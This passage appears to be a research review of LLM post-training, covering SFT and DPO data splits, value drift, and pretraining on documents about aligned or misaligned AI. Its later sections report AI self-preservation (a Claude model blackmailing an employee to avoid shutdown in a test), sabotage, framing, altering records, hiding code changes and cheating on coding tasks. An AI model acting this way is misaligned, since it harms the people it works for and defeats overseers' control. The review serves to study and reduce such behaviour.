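A developer doesn't need to find the best ratio precisely. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, repeated the experiment on the same four tasks with models of up to 14 billion parameters. Instead of a single best split, they looked for every share r of demonstrations that satisfies

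score(r) ≥ (1 − ε) × best score

where ε is the loss in performance that the developer will accept. With ε at 10%, the acceptable shares covered 55% to 75% of the whole range on most tasks.

This is compatible with the fourfold saving that Raghavendra and colleagues found, because scores rise slowly with the amount of data. Suppose that, with the best split, quadrupling the data raises a score from 60 to 66. A poor split that scores 60 with the larger amount is still within 10% of the best, but the best split could have reached 60 with a quarter of the data.

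The acceptable range was generally wider for larger models. Wang and colleagues point out that this is partly due to the definition, since 10% of a high score is a larger margin than 10% of a low one. The range also widened as demonstrations became more expensive than comparisons. The researchers recommend trying five splits on a small model and using the middle of its acceptable range for the large one. In their data, this choice scored within 5% of the large model's best in 94.3% of cases. All their training data closely matched the tests, and they don't know whether the method works for a general assistant.

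Using only SFT or only reinforcement learning is much riskier than dividing the data between them. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026), models learned to predict protein functions from 20,000 examples, split in different proportions between the two methods. With 20% in SFT, the model scored 0.95 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. With 80% in SFT, it scored 0.88. It scored 0.77 with reinforcement learning alone and 0.28 with SFT alone.

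Training settings can matter as much as the split between SFT and DPO data. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, DPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model 176 Elo points above its SFT checkpoint, enough to win about 73% of comparisons between the two. The worst combination of learning rate and β scored 295 points below the best, and below the SFT checkpoint. Raghavendra and colleagues used a fixed learning rate for each stage and a β of 0.1 in their main runs, so other settings might favour a different split.

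### The cold-start problem

Preference training often worked poorly without demonstrations. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. Applying DPO directly to the base Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters produced little or no improvement on any task. The 8-billion-parameter model eventually improved at summarization and instruction-following as the number of comparisons grew, but only modestly at mathematics. Spending under 10% of the budget on SFT before DPO raised scores on mathematical tests such as GSM8K by 15 to 20%.

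To see what had gone wrong, they read 50 GSM8K answers from each version of the 8-billion-parameter model. The instructions were to number the steps and put only the final number on the last line. In one problem, a pair of heels costs $33, a second pair costs twice as much, and a pair of boots costs $5 more than both together. The correct price for the boots is $33 + $66 + $5 = $104.

| Training after the base model | Answer to the boots problem | Average answer length (characters) |
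|---|---|---|
| None | $200, with no working | 289 |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Correct layout, but subtracts the $5 and gets $94 | 426 |
| 10,000 comparisons | Numbered lines that repeat a meaningless sum, with no final answer | 568 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | Correct layout and correct price | 446 |

The model trained only on comparisons learned to write more steps, but it didn't learn the layout and was hardly more accurate. Its answers were also longer than the training answers, which averaged 457 characters.

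The reference model explains part of this failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the layout depends on 15 fixed tokens, such as "Step" and the marks before the final number, and that the base model gives each a probability of 5%. The probability of all 15 is then 0.05¹⁵, or about 3 in 10²⁰. If a little SFT raises each probability to 95%, the probability of all 15 becomes 46%. For DPO with β at 0.1 to produce the same increase, the layout would need a reward about 4.4 higher than its alternatives, so judges would have to prefer it almost 99% of the time. SFT doesn't penalize moving away from the base model, so it can make this change quickly.

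If the penalty were the whole problem, lowering β should solve it. Raghavendra and colleagues tried this, and mathematics scores improved only slightly.

The comparisons may be another cause. The answers in them came from a checkpoint that had already learned the layout, so both answers in many pairs probably used it, and DPO mostly cancels out what two answers share. GPT-4o's scoring rules could also work against the layout. A correct solution that departed from it scored 4 out of 5, while an incorrect solution that followed it perfectly scored 3, so when the two were paired, the chosen answer had the wrong layout.

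### When preference training needs no warm start

An experiment on a small model seems to contradict the cold-start result. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. They had about 283,000 labelled pairs. For DPO, the correct label was the chosen answer and the wrong label was the rejected one.

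| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| SFT for 3 passes, then DPO | 89.77% |
| SFT for 9 passes, then DPO | 90.05% |

DPO did almost as well without SFT as with it. Feng and Yang ran each version once, so differences of less than 0.6 points may be due to chance.

The task explains the result. The model had only two possible answers, so it couldn't ramble or choose the wrong layout. The two losses are also almost the same here. Let s be the correct label's score minus the wrong label's score in the model's last layer. The probability of the correct label is σ(s), which makes the SFT loss

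−log σ(s)

The difference between the two labels' log-probabilities is s. Feng and Yang's version of the DPO loss leaves out the reference model, so it becomes

−log σ(β s)

The only difference is the factor β, which was set to 0.2. The result shows that DPO can replace SFT when the rejected answer is the only alternative to the chosen one. In an open-ended task, probability taken from the rejected answer can go to texts outside the pair, so the result is weak evidence about chat or mathematics.

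DPO improved on SFT by 0.18 points when Feng and Yang trained all of GPT-2's parameters, but by 0.78 points when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The budget studies by Raghavendra and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues both used LoRA, so a developer who trains every parameter might gain less from preference comparisons than those results suggest.

### Which stage sets a model's expressed values?

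The first fine-tuning stage may also settle which opinions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked these opinions through post-training with 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. They took the questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", from PRISM, a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries.

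At each checkpoint, the model wrote five answers to every question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The model's value on a topic T, written v(T), is the average of each of these three probabilities over all its answers on that topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

Bhatia and colleagues use two measures of change. Drift magnitude is the change in the share of a stance s between the start and end of a training stage:

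M = v_end(T)ₛ − v_start(T)ₛ

Drift time is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before the share first enters the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. For example, if support for a topic rises from 0.30 to 0.45 over 2,000 steps and first enters the interval around its peak at step 200, the drift magnitude is +0.15 and the drift time is 0.1.

SFT changed stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. The team trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on either WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, or Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. Training on WildChat raised the neutral share of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by just 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15.

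The datasets themselves lean in these directions. Among the examples most relevant to the 11 topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% resembled refusals rather than balanced answers, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to GPT-3.5, the model in those conversations.

They then continued training from the SFT checkpoints on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 comparisons from each. They used PPO, DPO and simple preference optimization (SimPO). SimPO has no reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and asks the chosen one to lead by a margin γ:

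L_SimPO = −log σ( (β / |A|) log π(A | x) − (β / |B|) log π(B | x) − γ )

where |A| and |B| are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers in tokens. The neutral share changed as follows with UltraFeedback:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change action | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal and conclude that preference training rarely realigns the values that SFT established. The changes are smaller than the 0.38 from WildChat, but "minimal" understates them, because SimPO's shift on climate change is larger than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that Alpaca produced.

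### The value gap

To explain the smaller shifts, Bhatia and colleagues scored the stance of each chosen and rejected answer as a set of probabilities. They call the distance between the two sets the value gap. If the chosen answer scores 0.6 for support and 0.4 for neutral, and the rejected one scores 0.5 for each, the gap is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14. Two answers that firmly take opposite sides have a gap of about 1.41. Most pairs in both datasets had a small gap. The answers differed mainly in length, tone and style, so training the model to prefer one to the other gave it little signal about which stance to take.

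The team tested this with comparisons that had a large gap. Qwen 2.5 72B wrote a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics. In one version of the dataset the supportive answer was chosen, and in the other the labels were reversed. The table shows how the share of the chosen stance changed in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had trained on WildChat.

| Topic | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
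|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | Oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

Preference comparisons can change a model's values a great deal. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that DPO strengthens stances the model already favoured after SFT and moves it only partway towards others. This fits their results for immigration but not for abortion, where DPO turned a mostly neutral model into one that opposed abortion in at least 90% of its answers.

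The differences between the algorithms are harder to interpret because DPO used a learning rate 20 times as high as PPO and SimPO did, which may explain some of DPO's greater effect. Weakening the KL penalty also made PPO move stances further.

PPO's effect also depended on the earlier SFT data. When the starting model was fine-tuned on Alpaca and the chosen answers opposed immigration, PPO raised opposition by 0.37, compared with 0.26 for DPO. PPO trains on the model's own answers, and a model fine-tuned on WildChat writes so many neutral answers and refusals that the reward model may rarely have an opinion to reward, while an Alpaca model takes sides more often. These figures are uncertain because the paper prints the same magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, and one set is presumably a mistake.

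The two teams' results also differ on β in DPO. Raghavendra and colleagues found that a lower β let the model move further from its base version, as the formula for the ideal model predicts. Bhatia and colleagues found that a lower β kept stances closer to the SFT checkpoint. This may be because β also multiplies every DPO update, so a low value can slow training. But common optimizers rescale updates, which should remove much of that effect.

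### Why balanced comparisons leave an opinion in place

Demonstrations and comparisons also differ when the data contains both sides of a question. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 200 American survey questions on which most Democrats gave a different answer from most Republicans. They used SFT to make 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, on data that ranged from 0% to 100% Democratic answers, then trained each version again on a range of mixtures.

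A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture removed the partisan lean from all 11 versions, but DPO on a balanced mixture left each version close to where it had started. DPO brought a strongly partisan version back to an even split only when a clear majority of the comparisons favoured the other party.

The two losses predict this difference. Suppose that a fraction q of the data favours the Democratic answer to a question and the rest favours the Republican one. SFT makes the model match the data, so after enough training

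log-odds of Democratic answer = ln[q / (1 − q)]

whatever the model answered before. If each comparison sets one party's answer against the other's, the ideal DPO result is

log-odds of Democratic answer = log-odds in reference model + (1/β) · ln[q / (1 − q)]

With balanced data, q is 0.5, so the last term is zero and the model's answer probabilities stay as they were after SFT. If the reference model gives the Democratic answer 99% of the time and β is 0.1, about 61% of the comparisons must favour the Republican answer for the trained model to give each answer half the time.

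The same formula predicts that DPO exaggerates small majorities in the preference data. With β at 0.1, a 60% majority multiplies the odds by about 58, which would take a model from 50% to 98%. Liu and colleagues found that DPO amplified imbalances in the data, but SFT did too, which the formula doesn't predict.

### Habits that change during preference training

Some behaviours change sharply during preference training, which seems to contradict the idea that SFT sets a model's values. Examples given earlier include OLMo 2's compliance with a harmful request that had a word limit, and Olmo 3's rise in sycophancy during DPO.

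The value gap explains part of the conflict. Few public comparisons pair an answer that favours immigration with one that opposes it, but many reward a model for writing at length, sounding confident or, in OLMo 2's case, complying instead of refusing. A preference dataset can therefore leave a model's politics almost unchanged while greatly changing how readily it refuses.

Sycophancy doesn't fit as neatly, because the Olmo 3 comparisons had no visible preference for it. A small value gap in each pair therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour will stay the same. The gap measures only the size of a difference, while DPO also responds to its direction. Small differences that all point the same way can add up to a larger effect than big differences that cancel out. Suppose 52% of chosen answers and 48% of rejected ones support a policy. With β at 0.1, the formula used earlier to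 predict sycophancy from two teachers implies that full training would multiply the odds of support by about five. Real training usually stops well short of that, but a difference this small would be almost impossible to notice by reading the pairs.

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* provides evidence from a commercial model family that suggests SFT shapes safety behaviour more than the reinforcement learning after it. A Google DeepMind team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT, using Gemini's own data mixture, and compared them with the released models, which had also been through reinforcement learning. The two kinds of model behaved very similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a coding task that tempts models to cheat. The team had not expected this and does not claim that it holds for other model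 families.

Readers of the post objected to Google DeepMind's interpretation. One suggested that Gemini's safety training in the later stages might be weak, in which case a developer with stronger training would see a larger effect. Another asked how much of the behaviour was already present after pretraining, which the comparison can't show because both models had been through SFT. It was also unclear what the team counted as SFT, which can include training a model on the outputs of another model that follows special instructions.

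That last question matters because demonstrations can carry the effects of someone else's preference training. OpenAI models trained with human feedback wrote the answers in both WildChat and Alpaca. When a new model learns from GPT-3.5's refusals, its behaviour changes during SFT, but human preferences may have produced those refusals. Such traits are also difficult to remove. According to Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, filtering out SFT examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly.

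Attributing a model's values to one training stage is even harder when all the datasets lean the same way. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports the same political leaning in every pretraining and post-training dataset examined. The stances of Olmo models correlated with those of their training documents at 0.92 after pretraining, 0.96 after SFT and 0.93 after DPO, which are too similar to show which stage was responsible.

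Researchers can isolate the effect of preference training by first removing demonstrations that involve values from the fine-tuning data. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), researchers sampled 50,000 of Tülu 3's demonstrations and had a language model discard any that touched on one of 66 values. They fine-tuned base models on 19,748 of the remaining examples before starting DPO. This taught the models to follow instructions and made it less likely that their values had shifted before DPO.

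## Do the effects of pretraining data survive later training?

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a base model, so if demonstrations limit what preference comparisons can change, pretraining text may limit what both can change. Researchers test this by pretraining models on different text, giving them identical post-training and comparing the results. In small models, differences due to pretraining have been large and have lasted through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Results after reinforcement learning are mixed, and seem to depend on what the training rewards and how closely the tests resemble the pretraining documents.

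### Preference labels in pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to use preferences before fine-tuning. They wanted models to avoid offensive language, personal information such as phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the standard style guide. A toxicity classifier, a detector of personal information and a style checker scored each sentence or line of the pretraining text, and no people compared answers, despite the paper's title.

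The most successful method, conditional training, puts a marker before each sentence. A sentence that scores above a threshold gets a "good" marker, and any other gets a "bad" one. If cᵢ is the marker and xᵢ the sentence, the loss is

L = −Σᵢ log π(cᵢ, xᵢ | all earlier markers and sentences)

The model still learns facts and grammar from the bad sentences, but it also learns that such sentences follow the "bad" marker. To get good text from the finished model, the researchers begin the prompt with the "good" marker.

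The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Discarding low-scoring documents also worked well, but it reduced the models' general ability more than conditional training did on two of the three tasks.

Korbak and colleagues then compared this with the usual order by taking ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of pretraining and using conditional training only for the rest. On personal information, the average score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers in the second half and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth. The model with markers throughout also resisted attack better. An automated search for harmful prompts needed ten rounds to do as much damage to it as one round did to a fine-tuned model.

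These results support giving more feedback as much as giving it earlier, because the model trained with markers throughout saw twice as much labelled text as one of the models it was compared with and ten times as much as the other. They also provide little evidence on whether the effects of pretraining survive later training, since the model had no further training on conduct after the labelled pretraining.

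In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) did add later stages. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and harmful requests paired with refusals. Three models started seeing this data at the beginning of pretraining, 20% of the way through or 60% of the way through, and a fourth saw only safe text. All four then went through the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, and one pass over GSM8K, a set of maths problems. Fine-tuning on harmless data like this often weakens a model's refusals.

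With ordinary sampling, introducing safety data 20% of the way through pretraining gave good results at every stage. Starting at 60% also worked well until the mathematics training, after which the two earlier starts did better in the paper's plots. The base model trained only on safe text complied with harmful prompts most often, perhaps because it had never seen a refusal or a warning. Earlier starts again meant more safety data, but here the model with the most safety data was not always the safest.

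### Documents about well-behaved AI

Web text contains many accounts of AI systems that deceive people or seize power, from science fiction to safety research. A model that learns to predict this text might behave the same way when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters, using 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion of midtraining text. They compared four versions:

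- The unfiltered model trained on ordinary text.
- The filtered model trained without documents that a keyword list flagged as being about AI or hostile non-human minds. The list removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, and other documents took its place.
- The alignment model trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well.
- The misalignment model trained on ordinary text plus the same amount of documents in which the AI behaves badly.

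The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. For each of the 2,671 questions that came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, the team had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind. It held out the other 1,503 questions, which were based on textbooks, by writing no documents for them.

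All four models then received the same post-training, using SFT and DPO data from Olmo 3. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. After post-training, each model's system prompt described it as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

| Model | Article questions, base model | Held-out questions, base model | Article questions, after SFT and DPO | Held-out questions, after SFT and DPO |
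|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Misalignment documents | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Alignment documents | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

The alignment documents reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9% before post-training. After post-training, the rate was 34% without the documents and 9% with them. The documents therefore cut the odds of a misaligned choice about eightfold in the base model and fivefold in the finished one. The effect carried over to the held-out questions, so the model had not just memorized the right answer to each scenario. Filtering also helped, but much less than adding good examples, and its advantage narrowed after post-training.

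Tice and colleagues also tried long stories featuring a kind and reliable AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with an AI companion. These improved test scores much less than documents about high-stakes decisions did. The team suggests that stories use many tokens on plot and scenery, but also that the main documents may have worked better because they resembled the test. Even the held-out questions, for which no documents were written, covered the same broad subject in the same two-option format.

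### How strong was the later training?

The documents about AI conduct added "about 1%" to pretraining, which came to 5.5 billion tokens. SFT used about 4 billion tokens over two passes, and the preference comparisons could have contained at most about 1.1 billion. The added documents therefore contained more tokens than all of post-training, most of which taught mathematics, coding and general chat.

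The safety examples in the post-training data mainly taught the model to refuse harmful requests from users, whereas the test measured whether the model itself would deceive people or seek power. Without a system prompt, the alignment model's rate rose slightly, to 13.2%. Tice and colleagues attribute such rises to this mismatch between the safety examples and the test. The experiment shows that a habit from pretraining can survive a large amount of training on other subjects, but it can't show that the habit would survive training on preference comparisons aimed at the same behaviour.

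Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because adding a tenth as many documents at the end of pretraining worked nearly as well. In one variant, the team added the alignment documents only during midtraining. In another, it continued training the finished base model on 1 billion tokens, split evenly between alignment documents and ordinary midtraining text.

| When the model saw alignment documents | Document tokens | Misaligned choices, base model | Misaligned choices, after SFT and DPO | Average on seven ability tests |
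|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 33.5% | 0.49 |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 9.3% | 0.45 |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 13.8% | 0.47 |
| After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 9.4% | 0.47 |

Adding the documents at the very end of pretraining had the strongest immediate effect, but post-training undid more of it. The model trained on them throughout showed a weaker effect at first but kept it, so the two finished almost level. Adding the documents late is far more practical for developers, since they can start from an existing base model at a small fraction of the cost of a new pretraining run.

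A reader of the LessWrong post about *Alignment Pretraining* objected that the lasting effect probably came more from the content of the documents than from their place in training, and proposed giving an ordinary base model the same documents after pretraining. The third late variant comes close to that experiment, with fewer documents, and its result supports the reader's guess. The late variants also make the main finding more secure. The unfiltered model used a pretraining checkpoint from an earlier project, so chance differences between pretraining runs could have affected its comparison with the alignment model, but the late variants started from that same checkpoint and still improved greatly.

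The loss of ability was modest on average but uneven. In the model trained on the documents throughout, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on questions about everyday physical situations. When the team added the same documents to filtered text, those two scores hardly changed, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 35% to 24%. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so the team could not repeat the runs to measure how much scores vary.

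### The misalignment documents

Surprisingly, the misalignment model made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one after post-training (20.9% against 33.5%), although it had made more before it. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that learns a clear representation of bad conduct early is easier to steer away from it in post-training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* offers some support, since the least safe of its base models was the one trained only on safe text.

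The late variants don't fit this explanation. Models that saw misalignment documents only in midtraining, or only after it, made misaligned choices 67% and 74% of the time as base models, and still did so about 42% of the time after post-training. Perhaps early exposure helps and late exposure harms. But the misalignment model's rate had already fallen sharply at the start of midtraining, even though the share of misalignment documents had not changed. With only one run per condition, chance variation in training could also explain the results.

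The unfiltered model may also look worse than it is, because it favoured answers based on their position more than any other model Tice and colleagues trained. They asked every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%, whatever its values. Some of the unfiltered model's 33.5% may reflect this bias.

Two existing Allen Institute models were trained without the added documents. On the same questions and with the same system prompt, Olmo 3 7B made misaligned choices 13.3% of the time and OLMo 2 7B 7.7%. Olmo 3 shares its SFT and DPO data with the experimental models, but it had nearly 12 times as much pretraining text and further post-training. Additional training without such documents can apparently produce much of the same effect, at least on multiple-choice questions.

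### Further fine-tuning

Harmless fine-tuning did not bring back the old behaviour. Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, and each model showed that behaviour about as often as it had after post-training. This contradicts earlier work suggesting that models drift back towards their pretraining behaviour, though Python exercises have little influence on how a model behaves.

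Alignment documents did not, however, prevent emergent misalignment after harmful fine-tuning. The team trained each model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice. All four models became broadly misaligned, and none of the four kinds of pretraining gave consistent protection. After training on the financial advice, one of the alignment models recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

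Pretraining can still affect how far such damage spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses small models and artificial tasks that each have a desired and an undesired version. The researchers varied the share of undesired versions in pretraining, used SFT to teach the desired ones, and then trained the model on the undesired version of a single task. For a hard task, the ratio of the change in other areas to the change in the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the undesired share in pretraining grew. For an easy task, the share made little difference. Pretraining data therefore had an effect that SFT did not remove and that appeared only after the later harmful training.

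Documents can also describe in advance the contexts in which a model may behave badly. Edward James Young and co-authors midtrained Nemotron 120B, a much larger model, on documents saying that AIs may be misaligned in a special mode, signalled by a new token, but are otherwise aligned. They report that this controlled where misalignment from later training appeared. Their documents covered how the model should generalize from bad examples, whereas those in *Alignment Pretraining* only described good conduct.

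### The same documents before reasoning training

The post-training in *Alignment Pretraining* stopped at DPO, so it left out long reinforcement learning, the stage that now takes the most compute. Geodesic Research, the non-profit behind the study, has since made the persistence of pretraining effects through that stage its main research aim.

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) provides one test. OpenAI took a base model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the alignment documents from Tice and colleagues, a second on the same amount of misalignment documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

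The effect was weaker on tests that resembled the documents less. On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the earlier study. The team also ran seven chat tests, which covered deception, harmful advice and compliance with OpenAI's rules, among other things. On five of them, the model trained on alignment documents and the one trained on misalignment documents did about equally well. On all seven, both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores were indistinguishable.

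OpenAI suggests that documents about AI conduct of either kind may make the subject more prominent to the model, which then learns good conduct more readily during reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues give a similar explanation for their misalignment model. Reinforcement learning also changed behaviour more than the documents did. Scores on nearly all the chat tests improved during reinforcement learning, even though none of its tasks concerned safety.

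The result seriously limits what can be claimed about lasting effects, but it comes from one set of documents in one amount. Leaving out safety training made the documents' own effect easier to see, but it also meant the experiment could not show whether they help later safety training work better, which is how a developer would normally use them.

### Blackmail and the pretraining prior

Anthropic reached a more favourable conclusion using different documents. Its Claude 4 models had behaved badly in a fictional test scenario where an AI agent reads company email, learns that an employee plans to shut it down, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee in up to 96% of runs. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated what caused this behaviour and which data would correct it.

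Kutasov and colleagues concluded that such behaviour came from a gap in post-training, not from post-training accidentally rewarding it. Nearly all the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful and harmless was ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using tools as an agent. They argue that in the unfamiliar setting the model reverted to its pretraining prior, the behaviour that pretraining text makes likely when later training gives no guidance. It treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued the way an AI in such a story might.

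Several observations support this. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, describes running a scaled-down version of the alignment part of post-training on a smaller model. Misalignment fell slightly and then levelled off, as expected if this training neither caused the behaviour nor did much to correct it. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, so its good conduct seemed partly tied to the character that safety training had shaped. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs before ordinary SFT also reduced misalignment, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

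The evidence for a gap is stronger than the evidence for its source. Kutasov and colleagues think the model most likely learned from science fiction to expect bad behaviour. But stories about good AIs could improve its conduct even if the bad behaviour came from somewhere else, such as accounts of human office politics.

### Which data filled the gap?

Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misalignment by training on situations like the test. They generated scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude declined to do so. SFT on these 30 million tokens reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Choosing transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used as the reward model for RLHF worked even worse. The researchers believe that this model,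 like Claude, was a poor judge of proper behaviour in such situations. More comparisons of ordinary chat would probably not have helped.

Training on better answers to the same kind of scenario reduced misalignment far more. To produce these answers, the team added instructions that led Claude to discuss its values and reasons, then removed the instructions before training. Misalignment fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when the dataset grew to 85 million tokens.

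A dataset of only 3 million tokens did just as well, although it didn't resemble the test. In it, Claude advises users who face ethical dilemmas. For example, an engineer at a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to act more often without human approval, and Claude discusses the risks and leaves the decision to the people responsible. The quality of the answers again made a large difference. When the team skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written constitution for the model, misalignment was 19% instead of about 1%.

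Because these were demonstrations, they show that a small amount of SFT data can correct a habit left over from pretraining if it covers the right principle. Training on near-copies of the test gave less assurance that a model would behave well in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

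The team also tried to change the prior directly by training base models on synthetic documents about the constitution, written as blog posts, podcast transcripts and papers, and on stories in which an AI acts well and explains its thinking. It then trained all the models on the same small set of general chat data. The best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than the 22% above because it covers only blackmail, in models with little safety training. The rate kept falling as the document set grew to about 350 million tokens, the most the team tried.

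The models also learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same material in question-and-answer form. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas from chat they may learn only that the assistant tends to make such statements. The stories were meant to shift the range of characters the model draws on, as the persona selection model would suggest. That shift was incomplete, since the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe.

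### Persistence through reinforcement learning at Anthropic

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the gains lasted using four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only general SFT. The other three had also trained on the constitutional documents, and two of those had further demonstrations about harmlessness or about Claude's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The versions that started out more aligned stayed more aligned throughout, as measured by the blackmail tests, questions about the constitution and a broader automated assessment.

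This differs from OpenAI's result, although both teams used roughly 300 million tokens of documents in their larger experiments. Anthropic's documents set out a whole character and its reasons, while OpenAI's mostly described individual decisions. The reinforcement learning differed at least as much, since Anthropic's rewarded the conduct that the documents described and OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to mathematics and coding problems. An advantage may last when later training rewards the same behaviour and fade when it rewards something unrelated. In the version of the blackmail scenario that OpenAI included in its chat tests, the model with alignment documents did best even after reinforcement learning, which agrees with Anthropic's result.

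Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Claude's training changed in many ways over that period, so the score can't be credited to the documents alone. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning tasks rewarded cheating, and that their tests cover a limited set of situations. Later case studies by Anthropic found other misbehaviour by frontier models in simulated workplaces, such as altering records and hiding a code change.

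### Documents that steer later fine-tuning

Pretraining-style documents can also influence what a model learns from later demonstrations. A demonstration shows the model what to do, but is often consistent with several reasons for doing it. In 2026, Li, Wichers and colleagues introduced model spec midtraining, which trains a base model on documents about the intended rules and values before fine-tuning it on examples. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) credit them in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* with first showing that such documents can shape how a model generalizes from examples consistent with more than one motive.

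Baines and colleagues tested this with an invented job, assigning crews to trading ships. One set of documents described AI dispatchers who follow a charter for sharing out work fairly. For instance, the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year goes first. Another set described dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice.

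The fine-tuning examples therefore gave no reason to prefer either principle. When the team then presented cases where the two conflicted, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Both models had received identical fine-tuning, so their opposite behaviour came from the documents they were trained on beforehand.

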